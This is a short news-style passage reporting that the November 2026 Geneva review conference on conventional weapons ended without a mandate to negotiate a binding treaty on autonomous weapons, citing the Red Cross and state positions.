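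The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument.

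About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a binding protocol in 2028, whatever the experts recommend.
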